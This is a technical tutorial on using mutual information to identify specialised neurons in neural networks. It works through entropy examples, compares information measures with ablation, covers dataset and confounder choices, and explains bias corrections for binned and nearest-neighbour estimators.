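# Finding specialised neurons with mutual information: estimation, bias, and comparison with ablation

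## What mutual information says about a neuron, and what specialisation means

Mutual information measures how much observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Claude Shannon defined it in 1948, and Robert Fano later named it. Neuroscientists have long used it to measure how much a brain cell's response reveals about a stimulus. Researchers also apply it to artificial neural networks, often to find neurons that appear to specialise in one class of image, one language or one grammatical feature.

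Using mutual information to find specialised neurons has two difficulties. First, nobody knows the true probabilities in the formula, so analysts have to estimate mutual information from a finite sample, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Second, a neuron can carry information about a property without that information affecting what the network does.

### A neuron in a ten-class network

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained several networks to sort images into ten classes. One of them, which serves as an example here, classifies the handwritten digits from 0 to 9 in the MNIST dataset. It takes the 784 grey values of an image, passes them through two layers of 100 neurons each, and produces ten outputs, one per digit. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies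 a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that image.

The task variable, Y, is the labelled property that the analyst looks for in the activations. Here it is the digit in the image, but it could also be the answer to "is this a 7?" or, in a language model, the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. The analyst runs the trained network on labelled images not used in training and records each neuron's activation with the image's label. Amjad and colleagues then rounded every activation to "on" or "off", with the threshold at zero for ReLU neurons. Using more than two levels had little effect on how the neurons ranked. Below, T is a neuron's activation, rounded or not.

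### Entropy and mutual information

Uncertainty has a measure of its own, entropy. Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, explain it as average surprise. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p, which is large for rare outcomes and zero for certain ones, and entropy averages this over all outcomes:

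H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Natural logarithms give nats, and 1 nat is 1.44 bits. Ten equally common digits have an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If 91% of the images showed a 1 and each other digit made up 1%, the entropy would be only 0.72 bits, because an observer who always guessed 1 would be right 91% of the time.

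Information is a fall in entropy. Ince and colleagues take the roll of a fair die: six possibilities, so log₂ 6 bits. Someone who learns that the result is even has three possibilities left, or log₂ 3 bits, and the difference is exactly 1 bit. Mutual information averages such reductions over everything the observer might see. Write H(Y|T) for the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Y that remains once T is known, averaged over the values of T. Then

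I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, also give the equivalent sum

I(T;Y) = Σ p(t,y) log₂ ( p(t,y) / (p(t) p(y)) )

which compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if T and Y had nothing to do with each other. Swapping T and Y leaves the sum as it was, hence "mutual": the activation is exactly as informative about the label as the label is about the activation.

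Mutual information can be calculated by hand for a small example with 1,000 inputs and one neuron. Half the inputs are positive, meaning they show a certain property, and half are negative. The neuron fires on 90% of the positive inputs and 10% of the negative ones.

| | Positive inputs | Negative inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Neuron is silent | 50 | 450 | 500 |

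The two labels are equally likely before the neuron is observed, so H(Y) is 1 bit. When the neuron fires, 90% of the 500 inputs in that row are positive, and the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. When the neuron is silent, the proportions are reversed and the remaining entropy is the same. H(Y|T) is therefore 0.469 bits, and the neuron carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the label, or 0.37 nats. The other formula gives the same value: 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531.

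The result may look low for a neuron that allows a correct guess nine times in ten, because bits are not percentages of correct answers and a few exceptions reduce mutual information considerably. Timme and Lapish use the example of two linked coins that land the same way up 80% of the time; by the same arithmetic, one coin gives 0.28 bits about the other. They also mention that a reported value of 0.05 bits tends to puzzle people. In the set-up above, that value would correspond to a neuron that fires on about 63% of positive inputs and 37% of negative ones.

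### Properties that matter in practice

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if T and Y are independent, meaning that the distribution of activations is the same for every value of Y. Many simpler measures, including a difference of means, can be zero even when the activation depends strongly on the variable. The usual example is a neuron that responds to both extremes. Suppose that images are equally often dark, medium or bright, and that a neuron fires on all but the medium ones. Its mean activation is the same for dark and bright images, and its correlation with brightness is zero. But if the neuron is silent, the image must be medium, and if it fires, only two levels remain possible. Observing the neuron reduces the uncertainty from 1.58 bits to an average of 0.67, so it carries 0.92 bits of information about brightness. Ince and colleagues plot a row of relationships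 with zero correlation and positive mutual information.

Timme and Lapish point out that a value in bits does not show whether a relationship is excitatory or inhibitory, or provide a model of how the system works. A neuron that fires on 10% of positive inputs and 90% of negative ones carries 0.531 bits, the same as a neuron with those rates reversed. If neurons are ranked by their information about French text, some near the top are therefore likely to be ones that stop firing when French appears.

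Invertible rescaling does not change mutual information. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by 100, or subtracting their mean, leaves the value the same because an observer could undo the operation. The appendix of *Estimating Mutual Information* gives a short proof for continuous variables. A smooth invertible map of the activation multiplies the joint density and the activation's own density by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio inside the logarithm. *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves this for all continuous injective maps, which never send two different values to the same one. ReLU is not injective, because it sends every negative sum to zero, so it can reduce the information a neuron carries but cannot increase it.

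This invariance lets an analyst compare neurons whose activations have very different ranges. But it also means that mutual information does not reflect the scale of an activation, which directly affects the network's output. The next layer multiplies each activation by fixed weights, so with weights of similar size, an activation that varies between 0 and 0.001 changes the output far less than one that varies between 0 and 10, even though the two can carry exactly the same information about Y.

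For a discrete Y, mutual information cannot exceed H(Y), because the remaining uncertainty about Y cannot be negative. For ten balanced digit classes the maximum is 3.32 bits, so any higher estimate is wrong. Estimates are also easier to interpret as a fraction of this maximum. Half a bit is half of the information in a balanced yes/no label, but only 15% of the information in the digit label. Because mutual information is symmetric, it also cannot exceed the entropy of the rounded activation. An on/off neuron therefore carries at most 1 bit about the class, however many classes there are, and identifying a digit takes at least four such neurons.

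### Two senses of specialisation

A neuron that carries a lot of information is not necessarily specialised. Two idealised neurons in the digit network illustrate this. One fires on every 7 and on nothing else, and the other fires on every digit from 5 to 9 and on no others.

| Neuron | Information about the digit (ceiling 3.32 bits) | Information about "is this a 7?" (ceiling 0.47 bits) |
|---|---|---|
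| Fires only on 7 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Fires on 5 to 9 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Ranking the neurons by mutual information with the digit puts the second well ahead of the first, although most people would call the first one specialised. Amjad and colleagues noticed that neurons which single out one class can have low mutual information, especially when there are many classes. They therefore added a measure of selectivity, which is how far a neuron's response to one class differs from its response to the rest. The choice of Y matters just as much. If Y is "is this a 7?" instead of the digit, the first neuron has the maximum possible mutual information.

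In the encoding sense, a neuron is specialised if its activation carries much more information about one task variable, or one class, than about others. In another common sense, a neuron is specialised if the network depends on it much more for one task than for others. For example, removing such a neuron from a digit classifier might cause accuracy on sevens to collapse while hardly changing accuracy on the other digits. Both uses come from neuroscience. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, observe that researchers usually identify functional modules in animal brains either from recordings of neural activity or from the effects of lesions, and that there is no consensus on how to define functional specialisation.

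Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion in an artificial network. The experimenter replaces a neuron's activation with zero, its mean or its value on another input, lets the rest of the network run as before, and measures how the network's behaviour changes. This is easy to repeat for each neuron because the experimenter has access to every activation. Silencing single neurons in a living brain is technically difficult, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) note in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*.

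Each sense of specialisation thus suggests its own way of selecting neurons. An analyst interested in encoding computes the information between every neuron and Y and keeps the highest values. An analyst interested in need ablates the neurons and keeps those whose removal damages the chosen task most, relative to the others. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, put the two ideas into one formula, although they started from average activations and not from mutual information. Their index is

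(largest value for any class − average over the other classes) / (largest value + average over the other classes)

and they computed it once with a neuron's mean activation for each class and once with the change in accuracy for each class after its ablation. Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 3 on sevens and 1 on the other digits, and that its removal costs 6 percentage points of accuracy on threes and 2 on the rest. Both versions of the index come to 0.5. By its activations this is a neuron for sevens, and by its ablation a neuron for threes.

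### Encoded and used information

The two senses rest on a distinction between encoded information, which an observer can read from the activations, and used information, which the rest of the network relies on to produce its output. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives a separate test for each. Activations encode information about a property if their mutual information with it is high enough. The network uses that information if the output gets worse when an intervention reduces the information but otherwise leaves the activations unchanged.

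No value of mutual information is enough on its own to pass the second test, because mutual information is calculated only from activations and labels and does not depend on what the later layers do with the activation. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero could still carry 0.53 bits. The same limit applies to a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict Y from activations. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties from a language model's representations and measured the effect on its behaviour. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task.

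Ablating a whole neuron is a cruder intervention than the one Harding describes, because it removes everything the neuron encodes, not just its information about Y. If the output then gets worse, the network was using the neuron, but not necessarily for that information.

Two small examples from Amjad and colleagues show that mutual information and ablation can each select neurons that the other misses. In the first, two neurons always have the same activation, which is highly informative about the class. Having the same information in several places is called redundancy. A ranking by mutual information puts both neurons near the top. If one copy is enough for the later layers to reach the right answer, ablating either neuron alone does no damage, so a ranking by single ablations puts both near the bottom. The second example has two on/off neurons and two classes, and the class is positive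 exactly when only one neuron is on. If each neuron is on half the time, independently of the other, then each carries zero bits about the class, while the pair carries the full bit. Information that appears only when an observer reads several neurons together is called synergy. A network that computes its answer from this pair falls to chance if it loses either neuron, so ablation finds both neurons even though single-neuron mutual information misses them.

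Real networks contain a mixture of such cases, and researchers often use both methods together. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), for instance, selects class-specific neurons in an audio model by their activations, then ablates them to check whether they matter for classification. How well the methods agree varies between studies. Béna and Goodman found that measures based on probes, ablation and correlation broadly agreed about two modules of a small artificial network. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), Kadir, Hossain and colleagues ranked individual components of attention heads in five language models by information and by ablation, and the two rankings agreed on the most important component in only one of the models.

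## Setting up the measurement: the task variable, the activations and the data

Before estimating mutual information, an analyst decides what counts as a unit, how to record its activation and which labelled inputs to use. These decisions can change the estimate from near its maximum to zero for the same network.

### Neurons, directions and learned features

Mutual information can be calculated for any number T computed from the activations, such as one neuron's output, a weighted sum of many neurons' outputs (a direction), or a learned feature. Learned features come from a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero.

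One reason to study single neurons is that networks usually apply their nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the network instead rotated the pair by 45 degrees, applied ReLU and rotated it back, the result would be (1, −1), because the first rotation gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Without ReLU, the two rotations would always cancel out and no set of axes would be special. Researchers call the axes that the nonlinear function makes special a privileged basis. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) argues that neurons are more likely to be individually meaningful where such a basis exists.

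In a language model, this argument implies recording activations just after the nonlinear function. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which expands a token's representation into thousands of hidden values, applies the nonlinear function to each, and mixes the results into a shorter output. The neurons are the hidden values after the function has been applied. The block's output has no privileged basis, and neither does the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

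*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of activations matters. The study looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could make a verb agree with its subject while every other unit was held at its average. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output values. With a better method of scoring the units, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, a result comparable to that of sparse autoencoder features.

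Superposition weakens the case for measuring neurons one at a time. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many features. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Suppose ten unrelated features each occur in 1% of inputs, never two at once. A neuron that fires on exactly one of them carries 0.081 bits about that feature, the maximum possible, while a neuron that fires on all ten carries 0.034 bits about each. A ranking of single neurons can therefore miss a feature that several neurons together identify well, as Gurnee and colleagues found with three neurons that respond to "social security".

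Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the view that neurons are polysemantic. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the standard evidence for superposition was misread, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata acknowledges that this figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. In a companion study of another Qwen model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons have a single role or one dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic.

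Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is weaker support for single-neuron mutual information than it may seem, because mutual information averages over inputs. A neuron that contributes one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others would pass this test and still carry less information about each. Whether a neuron looks specialised also depends on the choice of Y. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. This neuron looks polysemantic if Y is the topic, but specialised if Y is whether the next word is "John".

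There is also a theoretical argument for using neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. But even if most neurons have one job, a task may still need many of them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

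The alternatives also have drawbacks. Arora and colleagues note that learned features only approximate the original network and can split one concept into several. Directions are easy to fit to any label. An analyst who searches a layer for the direction most informative about Y is in effect training a probe, and learns more about the layer as a whole than about any part of it. A direction also doesn't necessarily represent one concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths.

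MLP neurons, recorded after the nonlinear function, are thus a reasonable default for studying specialisation, provided that the analyst also examines small groups of them. An on/off threshold at zero is a suitable way to round their activations in ReLU models, but many recent models use functions that allow negative outputs. In their 2026 work, Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. In models with negative outputs, a threshold at zero puts strongly negative activations in the same class as slightly negative ones. Using three levels (strongly negative, weak and strongly positive) keeps them apart.

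### Why the label gives a finite value

Some studies measure how much information the activations carry about the input, X, instead of the label. In a deterministic network, where the same input always produces the same activations, this quantity is usually infinite if the input is continuous. If we divide the range of one neuron's activation into n equally likely intervals, the input determines the interval, so the input and the interval share log₂ n bits. This is 10 bits for 1,024 intervals and 20 bits for about a million, and it grows without limit as n increases. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) gives a similar proof.

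Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that the neurons' information about the input is infinite for almost every choice of weights if they use common smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, or leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. Their theorem doesn't cover ordinary ReLU, because it can send a whole range of inputs to zero, but a ReLU neuron's information about the input is still infinite if its positive activations vary continuously. Computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the value finite but not more useful. For a 32-bit number between −1 and 1, *GILBO* (2018) gives a value of 26 bits, which is a property of the number format.

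A discrete label avoids the problem, because an activation cannot remove more uncertainty about the label than its entropy, H(Y). A single neuron's mutual information with the label is usually well below this maximum, because different classes produce overlapping activations. For example, a neuron that detects sevens might usually give 3 on sevens and 1 on other digits, but an activation of 2 could come from either.

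The mutual information between a whole layer and Y may be uninformative even when it is finite. An invertible layer, like an invertible rescaling, loses no information, so it carries exactly as much about Y as the input does. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, points out that most networks behave this way on any finite dataset, because different inputs produce different activations. For example, suppose a dataset contains 10,000 distinct digit images in ten balanced classes. A layer that never gives two images the same activations carries log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits about which image it received, including all 3.32 bits about the digit. A layer with random weights would normally reach the same values, so a whole layer's information about Y cannot show that the network has learned to recognise digits, let alone which neurons specialise in sevens.

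Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy is a sensible check for single neurons as well. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that probes and several other methods can give plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialised networks.

A single neuron's activation can appear to determine the label completely if it differs slightly on every image. A table matching each exact value to a label would be perfect for that sample but useless for new images. Estimators therefore have to treat nearby activations as alike, and the estimate depends on how close activations must be to count as nearby. Geiger illustrates this with 512 data points in four equally common classes, so the maximum is 2 bits. With very narrow bins, almost every point has its own bin and the estimate is close to 2 bits, whether or not the classes form separate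 clusters. With very wide bins, nearly all the points share one bin and the estimate falls to almost zero. Adding random noise to the activations does not avoid this choice, because the amount of noise then has the same role as the bin width.

This dependence contributed to a long dispute about whether networks discard information about their inputs during training. Geiger reviewed about twenty studies with conflicting results and concluded that the apparent losses were often compatible with activations merely shrinking or clustering. A reported value in bits is hard to interpret without the bin width or its equivalent.

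### Choosing the examples

A neuron's mutual information depends on the inputs used to measure it, and the negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Gurnee and colleagues consider searching for a neuron that responds to politicians' names. If all the negative examples are other people's names, the data cannot distinguish this neuron from one that responds to any political content. Random tokens include few people's names, so using them as negatives makes it impossible to tell whether the neuron responds to politicians or to people in general.

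The measured information can depend heavily on which tokens the politicians are compared with. Suppose a neuron fires on every person's name, and 2% of random tokens belong to such names. The neuron carries 0.93 bits out of a possible 1 when the dataset has equal numbers of politicians and random tokens, but none when other people replace the random tokens. A better dataset would include other people, political text that names nobody, and ordinary text, and the analyst would compare the politicians with each group separately.

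Random negatives can also hide a neuron's responses to rare types of text outside the target category. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of research papers almost perfectly in their test data. In the raw text, however, paper titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest came from section titles, which were too rare among the random negatives to affect the score.

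Some labels apply to a whole passage rather than to each token. An analyst can then average a neuron's activation over the passage, but this measures the information in the average rather than in a single activation. Suppose half of all passages are French, and a neuron fires only on a random half of French tokens. Its activation on one token gives 0.31 bits about the language. Its average over a long passage gives almost the full bit, because the neuron is very likely to fire at least once if the passage is French. But a neuron that fires only on French nouns could produce the same averages as one that fires on all kinds of French words. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations to find candidate neurons for French, then recorded the activation on every token to rule out a neuron that fires only on nouns.

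Class balance limits how much information a neuron can carry about the label. A feature present in 1% of inputs has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so even a perfect detector carries less information about it than a mediocre neuron can carry about a balanced label. Dividing by H(Y) reduces the effect of balance but does not remove it. The neuron in the earlier example, which fires on 90% of positive inputs and 10% of negative ones, carries 53% of the available information when the classes are balanced. If positives make up 1% of the data, it carries 0.025 bits, or 31%, because most of its activations are now false alarms. A study should state whether it uses balanced data, which are convenient for comparing neurons across tasks, or natural proportions, which show what an observer would learn in ordinary use.

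Tokens from the same document are not independent samples. Ten thousand tokens from 20 documents contain at most 20 independent combinations of author, subject and style. If the French documents are about fishing and the English ones about tax, a neuron that responds to fishing will appear to respond to French, and more tokens from the same documents will not correct the error. More documents will help, and so will translations of the same texts. When an analyst holds out data for checking, each document's tokens should all be either in the held-out set or outside it.

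### Confounders and conditional mutual information

The fishing example involves a confounder, a variable related to both the activation and the label. In language models, the word itself is often a confounder. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared sentences that used the same word, such as "bank", or different words, with the same or different meanings. Across nine models, two uses of one word with different meanings activated more similar sets of neurons than two different words with the same meaning. In GPT-2, a small language model, about two thirds of the neurons that responded most reliably to a particular word barely distinguished its meanings.

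Conditional mutual information measures what a neuron reveals about Y to an observer who already knows the confounder, Z:

I(T;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|T,Z)

The analyst groups the data by the value of Z, calculates the mutual information between T and Y within each group, and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the data.

Suppose Y is whether a sentence is about finance, and Z is whether it contains the word "bank":

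| | About finance | Not about finance |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "bank" | 450 | 50 |
| Does not contain "bank" | 50 | 450 |

One neuron fires whenever the word "bank" appears, whatever it means. Another fires on every sentence about finance, whatever the words.

| Neuron | Information about finance | Information about finance, given the word |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on "bank" | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
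| Fires on finance | 1 bit | 0.469 bits |

Once we know whether a sentence contains "bank", the word neuron gives no information about the subject, because it always fires when the word is present and never when it is absent. It looks fairly informative only before we condition on the word. The finance neuron still removes all the uncertainty that the word leaves, which is 0.469 bits. This amount, H(Y|Z), is the maximum for the conditional values, so they should be compared with it instead of with H(Y).

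The method fails if the confounder and the label always occur together. If every sentence about finance contained "bank" and no other sentence did, H(Y|Z) would be zero and both neurons would score zero. Distinguishing the two neurons would require new data, such as sentences about river banks and sentences about loans that never mention a bank. Ait Hou and Hwa's design includes such cases by varying the word and the meaning independently.

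Conditioning can also raise the mutual information. Suppose the four kinds of sentence in the table are equally common, and a neuron fires only when a sentence either contains "bank" or is about finance, but not both. The neuron alone carries no information about whether the sentence is about finance, but it carries one bit once we know whether the word is present. This is synergy between the neuron and the word, so a high conditional value does not mean that the activation alone reveals the label.

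Finally, conditioning splits the sample into smaller groups, which makes estimates less reliable. Ait Hou and Hwa accepted words with as few as five sentences per meaning. That can be enough for a comparison averaged over 407 words, but the usual estimate of mutual information within any one group could be far too high.

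## Estimating the information in a single neuron

An estimator approximates mutual information from a finite sample. For one neuron, the sample is a list of N inputs, each with an activation and a label. The simplest estimators sort the activations into bins and count how many fall in each. Others use the distances between neighbouring activations. An estimator's bias is the difference between its average output over many samples and the true value. Simple binned estimates are usually biased upwards, and in small samples the bias can exceed the true information.

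### Counting activations in bins

The binned estimate takes four steps:

1. Divide the range of activations into R bins, without looking at the labels.
2. Count the inputs n(t,y) in every combination of bin t and class y. With S classes, the table has R × S cells.
3. Add up the counts for each bin, n(t), and for each class, n(y).
4. Put the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information, with empty cells counting as zero:

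Î(T;Y) = Σ (n(t,y)/N) log₂ ( N n(t,y) / (n(t) n(y)) )

Researchers call this the plug-in estimate, because observed frequencies simply take the place of the true probabilities.

The plug-in estimate tends to be too high because it counts chance differences between classes as information. Suppose a neuron fires on half of all inputs regardless of their label, and the analyst has 10 positive and 10 negative inputs. If the neuron fires on five of each, the estimate is zero, which is correct. If it fires on six positives and four negatives, the estimate is 0.03 bits, and for seven and three it is 0.12 bits. The opposite imbalances give the same values. The estimate is never negative, so its average over samples is above the true value of zero.

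Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated the average size of this error as a series in powers of 1/N. The first term follows from a property of entropy: if a variable has K possible values, its plug-in entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N) nats on average. Mutual information is H(T) − H(T|Y), so the errors in both entropies matter:

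- H(T) is too low by (R − 1)/(2N).
- Within class y, which has n(y) inputs and can reach R_y of the bins, the entropy is too low by (R_y − 1)/(2n(y)). Weighting each class by its share of the data, n(y)/N, turns this into (R_y − 1)/(2N).

Subtracting the second error from the first, and dividing by ln 2 to convert nats to bits, gives

bias ≈ [ Σ (R_y − 1) − (R − 1) ] / (2N ln 2) bits

where the sum runs over the classes. This is the Panzeri-Treves correction, which the analyst subtracts from the plug-in estimate. If every class can reach every bin, it reduces to

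bias ≈ (R − 1)(S − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 10 bins, 10 digit classes and 1,000 images, the bias for a neuron that carries no information is 81/1,386, or about 0.058 bits. With two bins it is 0.0065 bits. Increasing the number of classes also increases the bias. In *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical hierarchy*, Suarez Omedas and Williamson (2026) played 48 combinations of pitch and loudness to mice, 20 times each. With ten response bins, the plug-in estimate for an uninformative neuron in such an experiment would be roughly 0.3 bits too high.

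The shorter formula can subtract too much when some combinations of digit and activation bin cannot occur. For the neuron that fires on every 7 and on nothing else, suppose zero activations go in one bin and positive activations are divided among nine others. Images of a 7 can then fall in nine bins, but images of any other digit can fall in only one. The general formula gives a bias of (8 − 9)/(2N ln 2), or −0.0007 bits for 1,000 images, so the plug-in estimate needs almost no correction. The shorter formula would still subtract 0.058 bits from the estimate, when the true value is 0.47 bits.

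A reachable cell may be empty because its combination is rare and did not occur in the sample. Counting only the occupied cells would therefore make the correction too small. According to *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, the Panzeri-Treves method estimates the number of reachable cells with a Bayesian-like procedure.

### What coarse bins lose

Using fewer bins reduces bias but can discard real information. If four equally common classes produce activations near 0, 1, 2 and 3, the neuron carries 2 bits about the class, but with two bins the estimate cannot exceed 1 bit. The position of the bin boundary matters too. A neuron whose activation is about 3 on sevens and 1 on other digits is always "on" if the threshold is zero, so its on/off activation carries no information about the digit, although a threshold of 2 would separate the sevens.

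In *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, Ross (2014) measured this trade-off on simulated data with a known mutual information. The label had three values, and every bin contained the same number of points. As in Geiger's example, estimates were too high with small bins and too low with large ones. With 10,000 points, the best size was about 100 points per bin for one distribution and about 600 for another with the same class frequencies. The sample size and class frequencies alone therefore don't determine the best bin size.

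Ross did not correct the binned estimates for bias, so small bins look less accurate than they could be. By the formula above, bins of 100 points would add 0.014 bits to the estimate for an uninformative variable, while bins of 10 points would add 0.14 bits, most of which a correction could remove.

*Estimating Mutual Information* notes that bins with roughly equal counts work much better than bins of fixed width. This binning needs a small change for ReLU neurons, because many of their activations are exactly zero and cannot be divided among several bins. The zeros can have their own bin, and the positive activations can be divided into equal-count bins.

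### Correcting the bias by shuffling

Shuffling estimates the bias from the data instead of from a formula. Dimitrov, Cummins and colleagues (2014), in *Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations*, used it to study how neurons in the midbrain of mice respond to 14 different calls. Applied to an artificial neuron, the procedure is:

1. Compute the plug-in estimate.
2. Put the labels in random order, which destroys any real relationship with the activations, and compute the estimate again.
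3. Repeat the shuffle many times and subtract the average shuffled value from the original estimate.

Dimitrov and colleagues chose this method after testing several others, including Panzeri-Treves and extrapolation, on random responses that carried no information. Those corrections lowered the estimates, but the estimates still rose with the number of response categories. Subtracting shuffled values gave the correct answer of zero, as long as there were not too many categories. With too many, the estimate from shuffled data alone reached the entropy of the label, so real information could not raise the estimate any further.

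Subtracting the average shuffled estimate tends to remove too much from informative neurons, because shuffled activations spread over more cells than real ones do. For the neuron that fires only on sevens, the real activations occupy few cells and the bias is almost zero. After shuffling, positive activations appear in every digit class, and the average estimate is about 0.07 bits, slightly above the formula's 0.058 because most cells now contain only about one image. Subtracting it would reduce a nearly correct estimate of 0.47 bits to 0.40. Clawson, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, subtracted the average of 100 shuffles and noted a slight underestimate when the true information is high.

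Corrected estimates can also be negative, although mutual information cannot. Clawson and colleagues report an average of −0.01 bits in one condition, which means they detected no information. Replacing negative estimates with zero before averaging over neurons would bring back an upward bias.

The shuffle has to preserve any dependence between inputs. If a language label applies to whole documents, the analyst should shuffle the labels between documents and give every token its document's new label. Shuffling the labels token by token would treat thousands of related tokens as independent and make the shuffled estimates too low.

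### Extrapolating to a larger sample

Extrapolation uses the way the bias shrinks as the sample grows. It assumes that the average plug-in estimate has the form

Î(N) = I + a/N + b/N²

where I is the true value and a and b are unknown. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* describes the steps:

1. Compute the estimate on the full sample, Î(N).
2. Split the sample at random into two halves, compute the estimate on each, and average them to get Î(N/2).
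3. Do the same with four quarters to get Î(N/4).
4. Solve the three equations for I, which gives I = [8Î(N) − 6Î(N/2) + Î(N/4)] / 3.

For example, if the three estimates are 0.30, 0.36 and 0.50 bits, the extrapolated value is 0.25 bits. *Interpreting higher-order dependence in multimorbidity using cohort data*, a study of patients with several illnesses, uses a random half and a random quarter of the data instead of splitting all the data into halves and quarters. Analysing a single subsample of each size is quicker, but the estimate varies more by chance than an average over all the parts.

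Extrapolation usually leaves some upward bias because the series has further terms that the formula omits. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, compared it with shuffling on simulated pairs of neurons. With enough samples, both methods removed most of the bias, but extrapolation still usually gave a slight overestimate of the pair's joint information, and shuffling a slight underestimate. The researchers suggest using the two results as approximate bounds, and obtained better estimates by combining both corrections with weights fitted on simulations. They did not show these opposite errors for single neurons, but the reasons for them are not specific to pairs.

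For a single neuron with a few bins that each hold many samples, the Panzeri-Treves correction is the quickest choice. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, favoured simple binning with this kind of correction over an earlier "bootstrap" procedure. If shuffling and extrapolation give clearly different values, the sample is probably too small for that number of bins.

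### Distances between neighbours: the KSG estimator

Neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins. They use small distances where the data are dense and larger ones where the data are sparse. The best known is the KSG estimator, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced in *Estimating Mutual Information*. It requires two continuous variables, such as a neuron's activation and the brightness of the image, and it works as follows for each input:

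1. Measure the distance to every other input, defined as the difference in T or the difference in Y, whichever is larger.
2. Find the k-th nearest neighbour and call its distance d.
3. Count the other inputs whose T differs by less than d, whatever their Y, and call this number n_T. Count those whose Y differs by less than d, whatever their T, and call this number n_Y.

The estimate is then

Î(T;Y) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_T + 1) + ψ(n_Y + 1)⟩ nats

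where the angle brackets stand for the average over all inputs. The digamma function, ψ, is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and lower for small ones: ψ(3) is 0.92, while ln 3 is 1.10.

Replacing ψ with the logarithm makes the idea easier to see. About k inputs lie within distance d in both variables. If T and Y were independent, we would expect about n_T n_Y/N. Each input contributes the logarithm of the actual count divided by the expected count, or ln(kN/(n_T n_Y)). Suppose N is 1,000 and k is 3. If n_T is 50 and n_Y is 60, the expected count is also 3 and the contribution is zero. If n_T is 10 and n_Y is 12, the expected count is only 0.12 and the contribution is ln 25, or 3.2 nats. The digamma function corrects the error from taking logarithms of small counts.

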